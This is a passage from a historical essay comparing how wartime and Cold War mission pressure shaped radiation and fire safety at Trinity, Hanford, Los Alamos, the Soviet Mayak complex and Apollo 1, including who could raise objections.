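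The bomb exploded at 5.29 a.m. and the cloud drifted north-east. Monitors near the village of Bingham saw their readings climb quickly and then fall, and nobody ordered an evacuation. By early afternoon the soldiers, who had brought shelter and supplies for 450 people, stood down. Warren told Groves a few days later that the dust had been potentially "a very serious hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He wrote more frankly to Nolan, "Boy what a narrow escape." Warren thought a steady wind would have killed many people, and he recommended that any future test site have no inhabitants within 150 miles.

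Army agents had tried to map everyone living within 40 miles but missed the Ratliffs, two grandparents and their grandson, who lived near a canyon with some of the highest readings. Hempelmann calculated that the family received 47 r in two weeks, when the allowable amount was 1.4 r. Medical staff visited them several times, judged them healthy and apparently never mentioned a risk. "So we just assumed we got away with it," Hempelmann said years later.

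In testimony to Congress, Cordova (2021) quoted the CDC's finding that New Mexicans were neither warned before the test nor told about the hazard afterwards. The doctors had Hirschfelder and Magee's forecast in time to give a warning, so this criticism does not depend on hindsight. The extent of the harm is less certain. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute attributed 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers among New Mexico's 1945 population to the fallout, but only 0.3 per cent of all cancers. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (2023) estimated that some of the dust reached 46 states within ten days. Compensation took eight decades, but eligible New Mexicans can now receive $100,000 (Sisk, 2026). In November the Justice Department (2026) announced that awards to all newly eligible claimants under the compensation act had passed $1 billion.

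### Safety review: exposure limits and spare capacity at Hanford

The project protected its own workers much better. In 1942 Compton's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which designed the first reactors, set up a health division under the radiologist Robert Stone. Its members knew how radium had poisoned the women who painted luminous watch dials in the 1920s. They adopted an exposure limit of 0.1 roentgen a day, which American X-ray specialists had recommended in the 1930s. From 1944 the physicist Herbert Parker ran radiation protection at Hanford, where workers wore film badges and pencil-sized ionisation chambers to measure their exposure. Most recorded doses were well below the limit, and far below those at the Soviet plutonium plant a few years later.

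People who lived downwind of Hanford did worse. Used reactor fuel contains iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Plant managers can therefore remove most of the hazard by waiting before they dissolve the fuel to extract plutonium. After t days, the fraction left is

2^(−t/8),

or about 7 per cent after 30 days and half a per cent after 60. In 1945 the demand for plutonium kept the wait short. Nearly 700,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped from Hanford between 1944 and 1947, most of it in 1945. Releases fell sharply in 1946, when longer cooling became possible. That is about as close as this history comes to a comparison of one plant with and without wartime urgency. The public learned of the releases in 1986.

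Yet Hanford also had the project's most famous safety margin. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plant. Physicists in Chicago under Eugene Wigner had proposed a reactor with 1,500 tubes of uranium fuel in a rough circle through a block of graphite. DuPont's engineers, among them George Graves, filled in the corners of the block and raised the number to 2,004. John Wheeler, a physicist who worked with the company, had worried that some product of fission might absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. Several of the Chicago physicists thought DuPont's caution was wasting time.

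The first reactor started up in late September 1944. It ran at nine megawatts for some hours, then its power fell, and by the following evening the reaction had stopped. Hours later it restarted by itself, then faded again. Wheeler and Enrico Fermi worked out that the cause was xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of about 6.6 hours. Xenon builds up while the reactor runs, until too few neutrons remain to keep the reaction going. After the reactor stops, half of the xenon decays about every nine hours, and the reaction can restart. Adding more uranium solved the problem, and the 504 extra tubes had room for it. By early 1945 the reactor was running at its full 250 megawatts.

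DuPont kept this margin, even though everyone wanted plutonium quickly, partly out of habit. The company had made explosives since 1802, and its engineers were used to designing for faults that they could not yet name. The extra tubes also cost the company almost nothing, because the government repaid its costs. DuPont had asked for a fee of only one dollar because critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War. A reactor that stopped working, however, would have been a very public failure. DuPont also controlled the detailed design, so the physicists could complain about the delay but couldn't remove the tubes.

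Mission framing may even have helped justify the few hundred extra tubes, because a failed reactor would have delayed the bomb more than they did. The tubes protected output rather than people, but other precautions protected both. Safety rods that dropped into the core under gravity, with a boron solution as a last resort, guarded against a serious accident, which would have ended production and endangered the staff. A longer wait for the iodine to decay protected only the neighbours and reduced plutonium output every week, and the project cut this precaution back.

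### Safety review: the deaths of Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin

Physicists at Los Alamos measured how close a lump of plutonium was to a chain reaction by surrounding it, often by hand, with material that reflected neutrons back into it. On the evening of 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian returned to the laboratory to continue one of these experiments. The rules forbade him to work alone, but the only other person present was a security guard. He was building a wall of tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram core when his counters showed that one more brick would start a chain reaction. As he pulled the brick away, it slipped and fell onto the pile. He knocked it off and took the wall apart, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died 25 days later, aged 24.

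Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core to Alvin Graves, who was to take over his work. Six other people were in the room. Slotin was lowering a beryllium half-shell over the core. He had removed the spacers meant to keep it from closing completely and was holding up one edge with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and there was a blue flash. Slotin threw the shell off and probably saved the others, but he died nine days later.

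Wartime urgency can't directly explain either death. By then, no bomb depended on Daghlian's measurements. Slotin performed the fatal demonstration without planning it in advance, and no deadline depended on it, although the army planned to use the core in tests in the Pacific in July 1946. A more plausible explanation is that urgency had an indirect effect. During the war, physicists assembled these experiments by hand because remote-controlled equipment would have taken time to build, and they continued to do so after that reason no longer applied. The wartime work was dangerous too, and it may be a matter of luck that both deaths came later. In June 1945, an experiment with uranium in water irradiated several people without killing them.

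Habit is a plausible explanation for both accidents. Slotin had reportedly done the screwdriver demonstration about a dozen times. If each demonstration carried a 1 per cent chance of a fatal slip, he would have had an 89 per cent chance of completing twelve without one (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89), so he could learn very little about the danger from his experience. This is close to what Vaughan meant by the normalisation of deviance. Status mattered more for Slotin than for Daghlian. Slotin had assembled the core of the Trinity bomb and was the expert in the room, and nobody stopped him, though Fermi is said to have warned him that he would be dead within a year. Daghlian was junior, and nobody with him understood the experiment well enough to object.

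After Daghlian's death, the laboratory required critical experiments to have at least two people present, two neutron counters with audible signals, and a written plan that covered what might go wrong. More than two people attended Slotin's demonstration, but the rules still allowed assembly by hand. After his death, Los Alamos ended that practice and had operators use remote controls from about a quarter of a mile away. Nobody would be beside the core if an operator slipped, and safety no longer depended on someone contradicting the expert.

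### Dissent: arguing about the bomb and arguing about its use

Scientists at Los Alamos argued freely about technical questions, and a dissenter with evidence could change the bomb's design because everyone wanted a bomb that worked. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where scientists from different groups discussed the whole project, although Groves disliked the idea. In 1943 Seth Neddermeyer argued for implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, while most of his colleagues favoured a gun design, which fires one piece into another. Emilio Segrè's group then found that plutonium from reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for a gun to work. By August 1944 the laboratory had abandoned the plutonium gun and turned its main effort to implosion.

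Elsewhere, Groves's policy was to tell people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. Most of the tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know they were helping to make a bomb, so they could hardly object to it. The policy also hid dangers. Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Segrè noticed the problem on a visit, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it. Feynman was told to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there were told how the material behaved. The army agreed, and here too the objection served production.

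Objections to the project's purpose had no such advantage, even after its first justification had gone. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Dominance framing should then have weakened, but the goal became ending the war with Japan, and Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory never pushed harder for speed than after Germany surrendered. Ord considers the original race reasonable given what the scientists knew when they began, but that defence does not apply to the work after the winter of 1944. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, later said that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail.

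Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, is the only scientist known to have left because the German threat had disappeared. His essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) describes how security officers confronted him with a file of accusations that he was a spy. He refuted the main ones and left at Christmas 1944, on condition that he did not tell his colleagues his reasons. The official explanation was concern for his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore never heard the argument that might have made them consider leaving too. He thought that most of them stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, or hoped it would save American lives.

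The later objections came mainly from Chicago, where scientists knew what the project was for and had finished most of their part in it. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust and start an arms race. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Franck took the report to Washington but was unable to see Stimson. Compton objected in an attached note that it neglected the lives a quick end to the war might save. Five days later a panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. The proposal therefore received a reasoned answer, but none of the four panel members was independent of the project, and on 1 June Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb.

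Leo Szilard, who had done more than anyone to start the American programme, appealed directly to President Truman in a petition dated 17 July, which 69 colleagues in Chicago also signed. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. Oppenheimer would not let Teller circulate it at Los Alamos. Szilard sent it through official channels, but Groves held it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office, and Truman never saw it.

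We don't know that he would have decided differently. The signatories also didn't speak for everyone. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, 46 per cent favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15 per cent favoured whatever use was militarily most effective. Still, the petition had to pass through Groves, who ran the project it might have stopped.

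## Soviet plutonium production and bomb work, 1945 to 1961

The arms race that Franck and Szilard had warned about began within weeks of Hiroshima. In mid-August 1945 Stalin summoned his munitions minister, Boris Vannikov, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov to the Kremlin. Cochran and Norris, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, quote him as telling them, "Provide us with atomic weapons in the shortest possible time". The small bomb project that the Soviet Union had run since 1943 became a crash programme to end the American monopoly. The Soviet dominance framing had a firmer basis than the American fear of Germany, because the United States had the bomb and had used it.

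Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, who controlled the secret police, the labour camps and foreign intelligence, in charge of the bomb project. Under him, Vannikov ran the First Main Directorate, which administered the project, and Kurchatov led the science. The plutonium was to come from a complex in the southern Urals, now called Mayak. It had a reactor, a radiochemical plant that dissolved used fuel to extract plutonium, and another plant that made the plutonium into metal. By 1948 some 45,000 people, mostly prisoners and soldiers, were building it. Neither Mayak nor its city appeared on maps. Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, describes how the authorities shipped many prisoners who had served their sentences to remote mines in the far east, where they could tell nobody what they had built.

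The project soon fell behind schedule. Kosenko (2010), a physician who later treated people the plant had irradiated, writes in *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* that Stalin had ordered bombs for 1948. That deadline had passed without a bomb when the reactor failed in January 1949.

### Risk tolerance: the reactor decision of January 1949

The reactor had started up in June 1948. It held about 150 tonnes of uranium in roughly 40,000 small blocks, each in a thin aluminium jacket. The blocks sat in more than 1,100 vertical aluminium tubes that ran through a mass of graphite, and cooling water flowed through the tubes.

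Within a day, some blocks fused to the graphite and workers had to drill them out. The plant's director set a special limit of 25 roentgens for the job. According to Kosenko, the reactor's whole production staff reached that limit before the repair was finished, so managers asked for "volunteers" to go in again and then sent soldiers. When more blocks fused a month later, the First Main Directorate refused to let the plant shut the reactor down. By January, the plant's managers had already sacrificed people's health to keep the reactor running.

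Nobody had tested aluminium for long under such heat and radiation, and the tubes had corroded after five months. Water leaked into the graphite, which has to be dry to work properly. The operators stopped the reactor on 20 January 1949. They needed a complete set of new tubes with a protective coating, whatever they did with the fuel.

The reactor was designed to unload safely by dropping the blocks out of the bottom of the tubes into a pool, where water would shield the workers. But this would damage some of the jackets, and the plant could not reuse those blocks. Nobody could calculate whether the fuel contained enough plutonium for one bomb yet, and there was too little fresh uranium for a second load. The dangerous alternative was to pull the blocks up into the reactor hall with suction devices on long rods, sort them by hand and put the undamaged ones back. The blocks were hotter than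 100 degrees Celsius and intensely radioactive.

The shortage of uranium was real. Medvedev's production figures imply that the Central Asian mines yielded about 50 tonnes of metal in 1948, so replacing a full load from them would have taken

150 ÷ 50 = 3 years.

That is an upper limit, because many blocks would have survived and the Soviet Union was also getting uranium from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Still, the safe method might have caused a delay of many months.

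Beria, Vannikov, Kurchatov and Vannikov's deputy, Avraami Zavenyagin, together chose to save the uranium. A Russian history that Medvedev quotes describes the choice as whether "to save the people, or to save the uranium load". In 39 days, working round the clock in six-hour shifts, the staff removed about 39,000 blocks, or one every minute and a half, and inspected each by eye. Efim Slavsky, the reactor's chief engineer, recalled that all the male staff and thousands of prisoners took part.

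Kurchatov was one of the sorters. Slavsky said he was the first to step into the hall, and also recalled him sitting at a table one night, examining blocks through a magnifying glass. The staff had switched off the audible radiation alarm and made the warning light less sensitive. The light came on anyway, and they found strongly radioactive blocks in a drawer of his table. Slavsky thought Kurchatov would have died if he had stayed until the sorting was finished. Nobody knows his total dose, but the plant's museum has a film badge of his that recorded 42 roentgens in one day. Medvedev blames radiation for Kurchatov's death in 1960 at 57, which is possible but can't be established for a single person.

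The evidence about the decision is good for what happened but weaker for what the four men thought. Medvedev and Kosenko both rely on Slavsky's memoirs, published in 1997, and neither cites minutes from January 1949, so hindsight may have influenced the stark wording of the choice. The role of prisoners is also uncertain. Kosenko writes that security rules kept them out of the 1948 repairs, but Slavsky says thousands of them helped a few months later. Medvedev is sure that the operation had more victims than the Chernobyl clean-up, but he also says their number is unknown, so this is only his opinion.

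The men at Mayak chose a method that was certain to irradiate the people who carried it out, whereas the American physicists who tested the first bomb accepted a chance of harming people nearby. Urgency explains the Mayak decision well, since the method's only advantages were that it saved time and plutonium, but it doesn't explain why the managers could order thousands of people to do it.

### Risk tolerance: doses and illness

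Mayak's official radiation limit was almost the same as Hanford's, but its workers' average doses rose well above it. Cochran and Norris give the limit for 1948 as 0.1 rem in a six-hour shift, or about 30 rem a year. (For gamma rays, a rem is roughly equal to a roentgen or to 10 milligrays, the modern unit.) The average reactor worker received 93.6 rem in 1949, about three times the limit, and the average at the radiochemical plant reached 113.3 rem in 1951, nearly four times.

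One reason was that the plant processed its fuel too soon, as Hanford had in 1945. Used fuel blocks were supposed to cool for more than 20 days, but Kosenko writes that managers did not always wait that long. Even the full cooling period would have left up to 18 per cent of the iodine-131. The haste at Mayak also raised the doses of the workers who processed the fuel, whereas at Hanford it mostly affected people living nearby.

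Later studies give lower averages but show the same pattern. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* (Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2015) puts the mean external dose in the main plants at about 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, and at no more than 5 in the most recent twenty years. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* (Azizova, Grigoryeva and Hamada, 2026) gives a mean of 250 milligrays for 1951, which fell to 50 over the next decade and eventually to 8. These averages are probably lower partly because they cover all the main plants together and because Azizova and colleagues estimated the dose that reached the liver. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* (Zhang, Preston and colleagues, 2017) describes the total external doses at Mayak as substantially larger than those at Hanford. They were also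 larger, on average, than those of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors.

Researchers disagree about when monitoring of these doses began. Deltour and colleagues write that it was continuous from the start, while Medvedev cites an official Russian history that there was practically none in the first months. Zhang and colleagues note that the estimates come largely from film badges, supplemented with information about workplaces and job titles. Most likely the permanent staff had badges fairly early, though the badges were of doubtful accuracy, and the prisoners had none. A former worker whom Kosenko quotes remembered conscripts mopping up radioactive spills with rags and buckets for 10 to 20 minutes at a time, at 5 roentgens per visit. After three months and 45 roentgens, fresh conscripts replaced them. The published averages cover only the plant's employees, so they probably understate the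 doses across the whole workforce.

Doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 workers during the early years of plutonium production, according to official figures that also exclude prisoners and soldiers. Few of these can have been acute cases, since Azizova and colleagues found only 43 among 22,377 workers. The rest presumably had chronic radiation sickness, a Soviet diagnosis for the effects of repeated exposure, such as falling blood counts and exhaustion. The International Classification of Diseases does not include it, but some cases were unmistakable. Alexandr Aliev, a young worker at the radiochemical plant, received 668 roentgens in six months and died less than three years after he started work.

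Yet death rates in the plant's city, now called Ozyorsk, show no obvious effect of this. Deltour and colleagues found that between 1998 and 2010 men who had worked in the main plants died at about two-thirds of the national rate. They were also less likely to die of leukaemia than other men in the city, although only six of the workers died of it. The researchers suggest that death rates were low because the plant hired healthy people and the city offered better living conditions than the rest of Russia. The comparison also covered only people under 75. A worker who was 25 in 1949 turned 75 in 1999, so most of those who worked through the worst years had already died or passed the age limit.

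Studies of individuals avoid much of this problem by comparing workers who had high doses with workers who had low ones. Suslova, Efimov and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers*, summarise several that found more cancer at higher doses, particularly in the lungs, liver and bones, where plutonium collects. Azizova and colleagues looked at diseases of the heart and blood vessels. For radiation received at more than 25 milligrays a year, they estimated that each gray (1,000 milligrays) raised the death rate by 5 per cent. The average worker accumulated 0.43 gray in all, so the average increase would be at most

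0.43 × 5 ≈ 2 per cent,

which is far too small to see in a city whose workers had a death rate a third below the national one. The estimate is itself shaky. Radiation received more slowly went with fewer deaths, which probably means that the calculation had not removed every other difference between the workers.

### Risk tolerance: the Techa river and the explosion of 1957

The plant's designers planned to release up to 10 curies of radioactive waste a day into the Techa, a small river that supplied drinking water to villages downstream. They had found no better method in the time available and called this one temporary. When the government demanded far more plutonium in 1950, the tanks for the more dangerous waste filled up, and the plant released that waste into the river too. Releases reached an average of 4,300 curies a day, 430 times the planned maximum. By September 1951, about 2.75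 million curies had gone into the Techa. Some 28,000 people lived in the villages along it, and many had no other source of water.

The worst harm was close to the plant. Cochran and Norris report an average bone marrow dose of 1.64 grays in Metlino, a village of 1,200 people seven kilometres downstream. A study of 28,100 residents found a statistically significant increase in leukaemia. The figures for chronic radiation sickness are less reliable. Kosenko counts 1,159 diagnoses in the villages, most made between 1955 and 1958, after exposure had fallen. Brucellosis, an infection people catch from livestock, was common there and causes similar symptoms, and doctors had no blood counts from before 1949 for comparison. Some of the diagnoses were later withdrawn after a review.

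After 1953 the plant kept its most radioactive waste in buried steel tanks, which needed constant cooling. Some of the tanks' monitoring instruments failed, and the radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. Because the plant could not treat enough contaminated cooling water, the operators began cooling the tanks only periodically. On 29 September 1957 the duty team noticed yellow smoke and great heat near the tanks. They suspected the wiring, found nothing wrong with it, turned on the ventilation and left. Less than an hour and a half after the first report of smoke, a tank whose cooling had failed exploded with the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT. The explosion released 20 million curies, about a tenth of which drifted across the Urals in a trail some 300 kilometres long.

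The explosion killed nobody immediately. Managers moved the soldiers and prisoners nearest the tanks within about a day and set a limit of 2 roentgens a shift for the clean-up, so they had learned something about protecting people from radiation since 1949. But military builders made up more than 60 per cent of the clean-up force, and no one has found records of their doses.

This accident fits the normalisation of deviance better than a race to meet a deadline. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb eight years earlier, and the operators had come to treat tanks without working instruments as normal. Nothing suggests that a deadline kept anyone from restoring the cooling, although the waste came from making plutonium for the continuing competition with the United States.

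### Safety review: rules that came after the injuries

Nobody at Mayak could stop production on safety grounds without the consent of the people responsible for plutonium. In 1949 the four men who weighed the workers' health against the fuel also had to answer to Stalin for the bomb. No separate body set the dose limits or approved exceptions to them.

Safety rules came gradually, usually after people had fallen ill. Medvedev dates the first special regulations on workers' health to 1949, after several fatal exposures, which is hard to reconcile with the exposure limit that Cochran and Norris give for 1948. Perhaps there were no procedures to enforce the limit at first. The ministry halved the limit in 1952, the same year that masks against radioactive dust appeared. From 1954 or 1955, workers who had received more than 45 rem in a year were to spend six months in jobs without radiation.

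The plant's doctors may have been its best safeguard. After emergency repairs, supervisors sent workers straight to a special ward for blood tests. But doses were secret, and the medical department had no access to them until 1954, so it had to judge exposure from its effects, which could be too late. One group felt sick after digging a trench in contaminated ground outside the radiochemical plant, and everyone took it for food poisoning. After a few days of treatment, they went back to the trench. Doctors recognised radiation sickness only when the men's skin and blood began to change.

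The first serious review of the river came in 1951, more than two years after the releases began. A committee under the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov called for smaller releases, and the plant diverted much of its waste to Lake Karachay, a bog with no outlet. The inspection itself did damage when workers, to sample the bed of one contaminated pond, drained most of its water and silt into the pond at Metlino.

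### Dissent: what people knew and who could object

Most people at Mayak knew too little to object. Brown writes in *Empire of Calamity* that security officials made workers memorise complicated blueprints and procedures but kept them ignorant of the harm the materials could do. One man remembered a laboratory so short of chairs that the staff sat on plywood laid over containers of plutonium concentrate. The shortage of equipment was partly a matter of priorities, since the same plant had gold funnels and platinum beakers for solutions that would have corroded cheaper metals.

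The villagers knew even less. Officials first banned the use of river water in December 1952 but kept the order secret. They told people that the river carried brucellosis, then gave other explanations. The villagers had few wells and went on drinking from the river. A council of the First Main Directorate then asked the Ministry of Health to put something harmless but unpleasant into the water, so that people would avoid it without learning why. The ministry refused, which was a rare case of an outside body turning the project down, but its refusal left the villagers uninformed.

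Fear also kept information from the managers. On 15 March 1953 a shift supervisor, Alexandr Karatygin, poured plutonium solution into a container that already held five litres of it, which nobody had recorded. The combined solution started a chain reaction, and Karatygin lost both legs. An unnamed senior official later said that middle managers used to hide spare plutonium to cover shortfalls that might anger their superiors. This explanation is second-hand, but dose limits would not have prevented the hazard it describes.

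Eminent physicists could speak more freely. Pyotr Kapitsa, famous abroad for his low-temperature research, sat on the committee Beria chaired. In October and November 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria treated scientists with contempt. He complained that Beria held the conductor's baton but could not read the score. He also argued that the Soviet Union should find its own cheaper route to the bomb instead of copying the Americans, and he asked to leave the project. Stalin let him go in December. Kapitsa lost his institute the following year and worked at his country house until Stalin died. Stalin is said to have told Beria that he could dismiss Kapitsa but must not harm him.

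Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had more success raising concerns when they did not threaten the schedule. Shortly before the test of August 1953, he and his colleagues realised that fallout would endanger people far beyond the test site. Officials could drop the bomb from an aircraft, which would delay the test by about six months, or evacuate the area. They evacuated tens of thousands of people so that the test could go ahead on schedule.

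Sakharov failed when he opposed nuclear testing itself. In 1958 he published an estimate that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people, mainly through radioactive carbon that persists for thousands of years. The estimate assumed that even the smallest dose does some harm, which scientists still debate. Sakharov persuaded Kurchatov that new tests should be put off, and that September Kurchatov flew to Crimea to ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to delay them. Khrushchev refused. Testing later paused, and in July 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note arguing against resuming it. Khrushchev told him in front of the assembled leadership to make bombs and leave politics to others. Sakharov went back to work on the largest bomb ever exploded, which had a yield of 50 megatons and would eventually kill 500,000 people by his own estimate.

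Their status kept both men out of prison at the time, but neither got what he asked for. Kapitsa lost his post for criticising the man in charge. Sakharov kept his until 1968, when the authorities withdrew his clearance after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom was published abroad. Neither used his position to defend the workers at Mayak. Kapitsa had left before the plant existed, and Sakharov worked at a different secret site, so secrecy may have kept him from learning about the workers' conditions.

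### How much did the mission explain?

Ignorance accounts for some of the harm. In the late 1940s little was known about the effects of small radiation doses over many years or of plutonium inside the body. But the leaders knew that large doses kill. After Kurchatov started an experimental reactor in Moscow in December 1946, he reported to them that its radiation had killed the mice, rats and dogs in every test, even at low power. Slavsky said that the staff in 1949, except for Kurchatov, "simply didn't know anything".

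Secrecy explains the treatment of the villagers better than urgency does. Telling them the truth and digging wells in 1949 would hardly have delayed the bomb. Money mattered as well. The government stopped moving villages away from the Techa in 1957, partly because the plant's head of environmental monitoring advised that stopping would save at least 70 million roubles.

Coercion made the greatest difference to who suffered. Hanford also worked under extreme urgency and strict secrecy, yet its workers mostly stayed within nearly the same dose limit. DuPont had a reputation to lose and had to recruit people who could leave, while Mayak could replace exhausted conscripts with new ones. The comparison is imperfect because the Americans also had more money and far more uranium, so they never faced the choice of January 1949 in the same form.

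Mission framing still seems to have determined whether plutonium production or people's safety came first when the two conflicted, most clearly in January 1949. But conditions at Mayak did not improve soon after the first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, as they should have if the aim of ending the American monopoly had been the main cause of the danger. At Hanford, iodine releases fell within a year of the war's end. At Mayak, average doses in the radiochemical plant rose until 1951, and the heavy discharges of waste into the Techa River increased after the test, because the government now wanted many bombs. Its goal had changed from having a bomb to keeping up with the United States, which had no end date.

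Some of the habits may have lasted much longer. Slavsky, who was chief engineer in 1949, ran the Soviet nuclear weapons industry almost continuously from 1957 until 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident.

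## Apollo before and after the fire, 1961 to 1969

The United States ran its Moon program very differently from how the Soviet Union ran Mayak. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) worked largely in public, and astronauts could refuse to enter a spacecraft they thought unsafe. Even so, three astronauts died on 27 January 1967 in a fire on the launch pad, during a rehearsal that NASA had not classed as hazardous.

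### From a promise to a schedule

Yuri Gagarin of the Soviet Union became the first person in space on 12 April 1961. President John F. Kennedy soon asked his vice-president whether any space project gave the United States a chance of winning. On 25 May he proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". Five months earlier, scientists advising President Eisenhower had thought a landing would have to wait until after 1975. Kennedy's goal combined dominance framing with a deadline, but it also required the crew's safe return.

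George Mueller, who took charge of human space flight at NASA in 1963, restructured the programme around a schedule he thought achievable, but the schedule kept slipping. In December 1965 he listed the delays in a letter to the president of North American Aviation, which was building the Apollo spacecraft. NASA has published the letter with the *Phillips Report* (1965). Mueller had already cancelled seven test and flight spacecraft, partly to save time, and had moved the first crewed flight to a later rocket. He doubted that the company could meet even the new date of October 1966. By January 1967 NASA was aiming for mid-February.

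The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) defended the deadline as essential to planning and argued that without one, a programme of this size would need more and more time and money.

### Risk tolerance: the test of 27 January 1967

Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were to fly the first crewed Apollo mission, which NASA later named Apollo 1. Their rehearsal at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida simulated a countdown and several hours of flight, with the spacecraft running on its own systems. The rocket carried no fuel.

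The astronauts began climbing in at 1 p.m. Technicians then closed the hatches and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi). Air at sea level has a pressure of 14.7 psi and is 21 per cent oxygen, so the cabin held

16.7 ÷ (0.21 × 14.7) ≈ 5.4

times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air. In space the cabin pressure would have been 5 psi, which gives a figure of only 1.6. Many materials that smoulder in air burn fiercely in so much oxygen. The cabin contained nylon nets for catching loose objects, strips of Velcro and other combustible material, some of it there only for the test.

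Radio trouble repeatedly interrupted the countdown. At 6.31 p.m. one of the astronauts reported a fire. NASA's investigators never established what started it, but the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* gives the most probable cause as an electrical arc near the floor, to the left of Grissom's couch.

Flames climbed the nets and spread across the ceiling, and the heat raised the pressure. The innermost of the three hatches opened inwards, so the crew had to let out the excess pressure before they could move it. It had an area of about 1,200 square inches. Even before the fire, the extra 2 psi in the cabin held it shut with a force of

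2 × 1,200 = 2,400 pounds.

In normal conditions the relief valve took about 18 seconds to bring the cabin pressure down. The Apollo 204 Review Board concluded that a wall of flame kept Grissom from reaching the valve, and that opening it would have delayed the bursting of the cabin by less than a second. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire, and its atmosphere was lethal ten seconds later. The Senate committee put the time needed to open the hatches at 90 seconds or more. Even the Review Board's estimate of 40 seconds from the inside, in ideal conditions, was too long. All three men died of asphyxia from toxic gases.

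NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch, like those on its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft, but decided that the risk of its opening by accident in space outweighed the benefit. It had left out a fire extinguisher partly because some types gave off toxic fumes. But both choices relied on the belief that the designers had removed every possible source of ignition, and they left the crew without other protection when that belief proved wrong.

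### Safety review: what one classification removed

Staff at Kennedy routinely classed a test as hazardous only if it involved a fuelled rocket, propellants that ignite on contact, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosives or an altitude chamber, which reproduces the low pressure of space. The rehearsal involved none of these. North American's safety office drew up the list of hazardous tests from an outline, and the NASA and Air Force safety offices reviewed it. Those offices examined only the procedures for tests on the list, so none of them had to approve the rehearsal's.

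A panel of the Apollo 204 Review Board traced the consequences of that decision. Neither the trained escape team nor its heavy-duty tool for removing the hatches was at the pad. No firefighters or doctors were standing by. The technicians on duty had never practised opening the hatches in an emergency, and most of their gas masks could filter out toxic vapour but not dense smoke. The technicians worked in relays, largely by touch, and feared that the escape rocket above them would ignite. They took about five minutes to open all the hatches. The first firefighters arrived nearly four minutes after that, and the doctors arrived later still.

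A safety precaution had also helped put the crew in danger. In September 1966 the astronauts asked to practise an emergency escape. The planners added the drill to this rehearsal because the next one would use a fully fuelled rocket, which they considered hazardous. The drill required a suited crew in a closed cabin full of pressurised oxygen. The escape team was due to arrive for the drill after the main test.

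In November 1965, a NASA working group on emergency escape noted at its first meeting that it needed criteria for hazardous conditions, but put the matter off to its next meeting. Fourteen months later, the investigators found that the criteria were still incomplete.

Classifying the test as hazardous would probably not have saved the crew once the fire had started. Even with the cabin pressure already released, a trained team needed 70 seconds to remove the hatches from the outside, and the panel doubted that any emergency preparation would have prevented injury. The classification could have helped more by prompting a safety officer to question the amount of oxygen and nylon in the cabin, but even that is uncertain. Altitude chamber tests were classified as hazardous, yet the same spacecraft had spent more than six hours in the chamber with pure oxygen above atmospheric pressure, and apparently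 no reviewer objected then either.

### Dissent: warnings about fire

*The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter of a NASA history of the Kennedy Space Center, describes two warnings of this hazard from 1964. Emmanuel Roth, who surveyed the research on cabin atmospheres for NASA, warned that most fabrics would burn violently in pure oxygen and advised keeping combustible materials out of the spacecraft. Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American itself, wrote in an engineering journal that the danger was "especially great on the launching pad" and that nobody had found a way to fight such a fire.

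NASA had some evidence of its own. In a test for the Gemini programme, its engineers held spacesuit material in a propane flame in pure oxygen at 14 psi. The samples withstood the flame for three seconds but were burning after five. Oxygen fires also broke out at Air Force, Navy and company test sites between 1964 and 1966. The closest precedent was in the Soviet Union, where Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died in 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. But Soviet officials kept his death secret until the 1980s.

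Hendel and Roth were right, but nobody had to reply to a survey or a journal article. Their advice never became an effective rule about what could go inside the cabin, and the Senate committee later judged NASA's standards for combustible materials too low. Nobody seems to have formally objected to this particular test, though a formal objection would have been harder to overlook.

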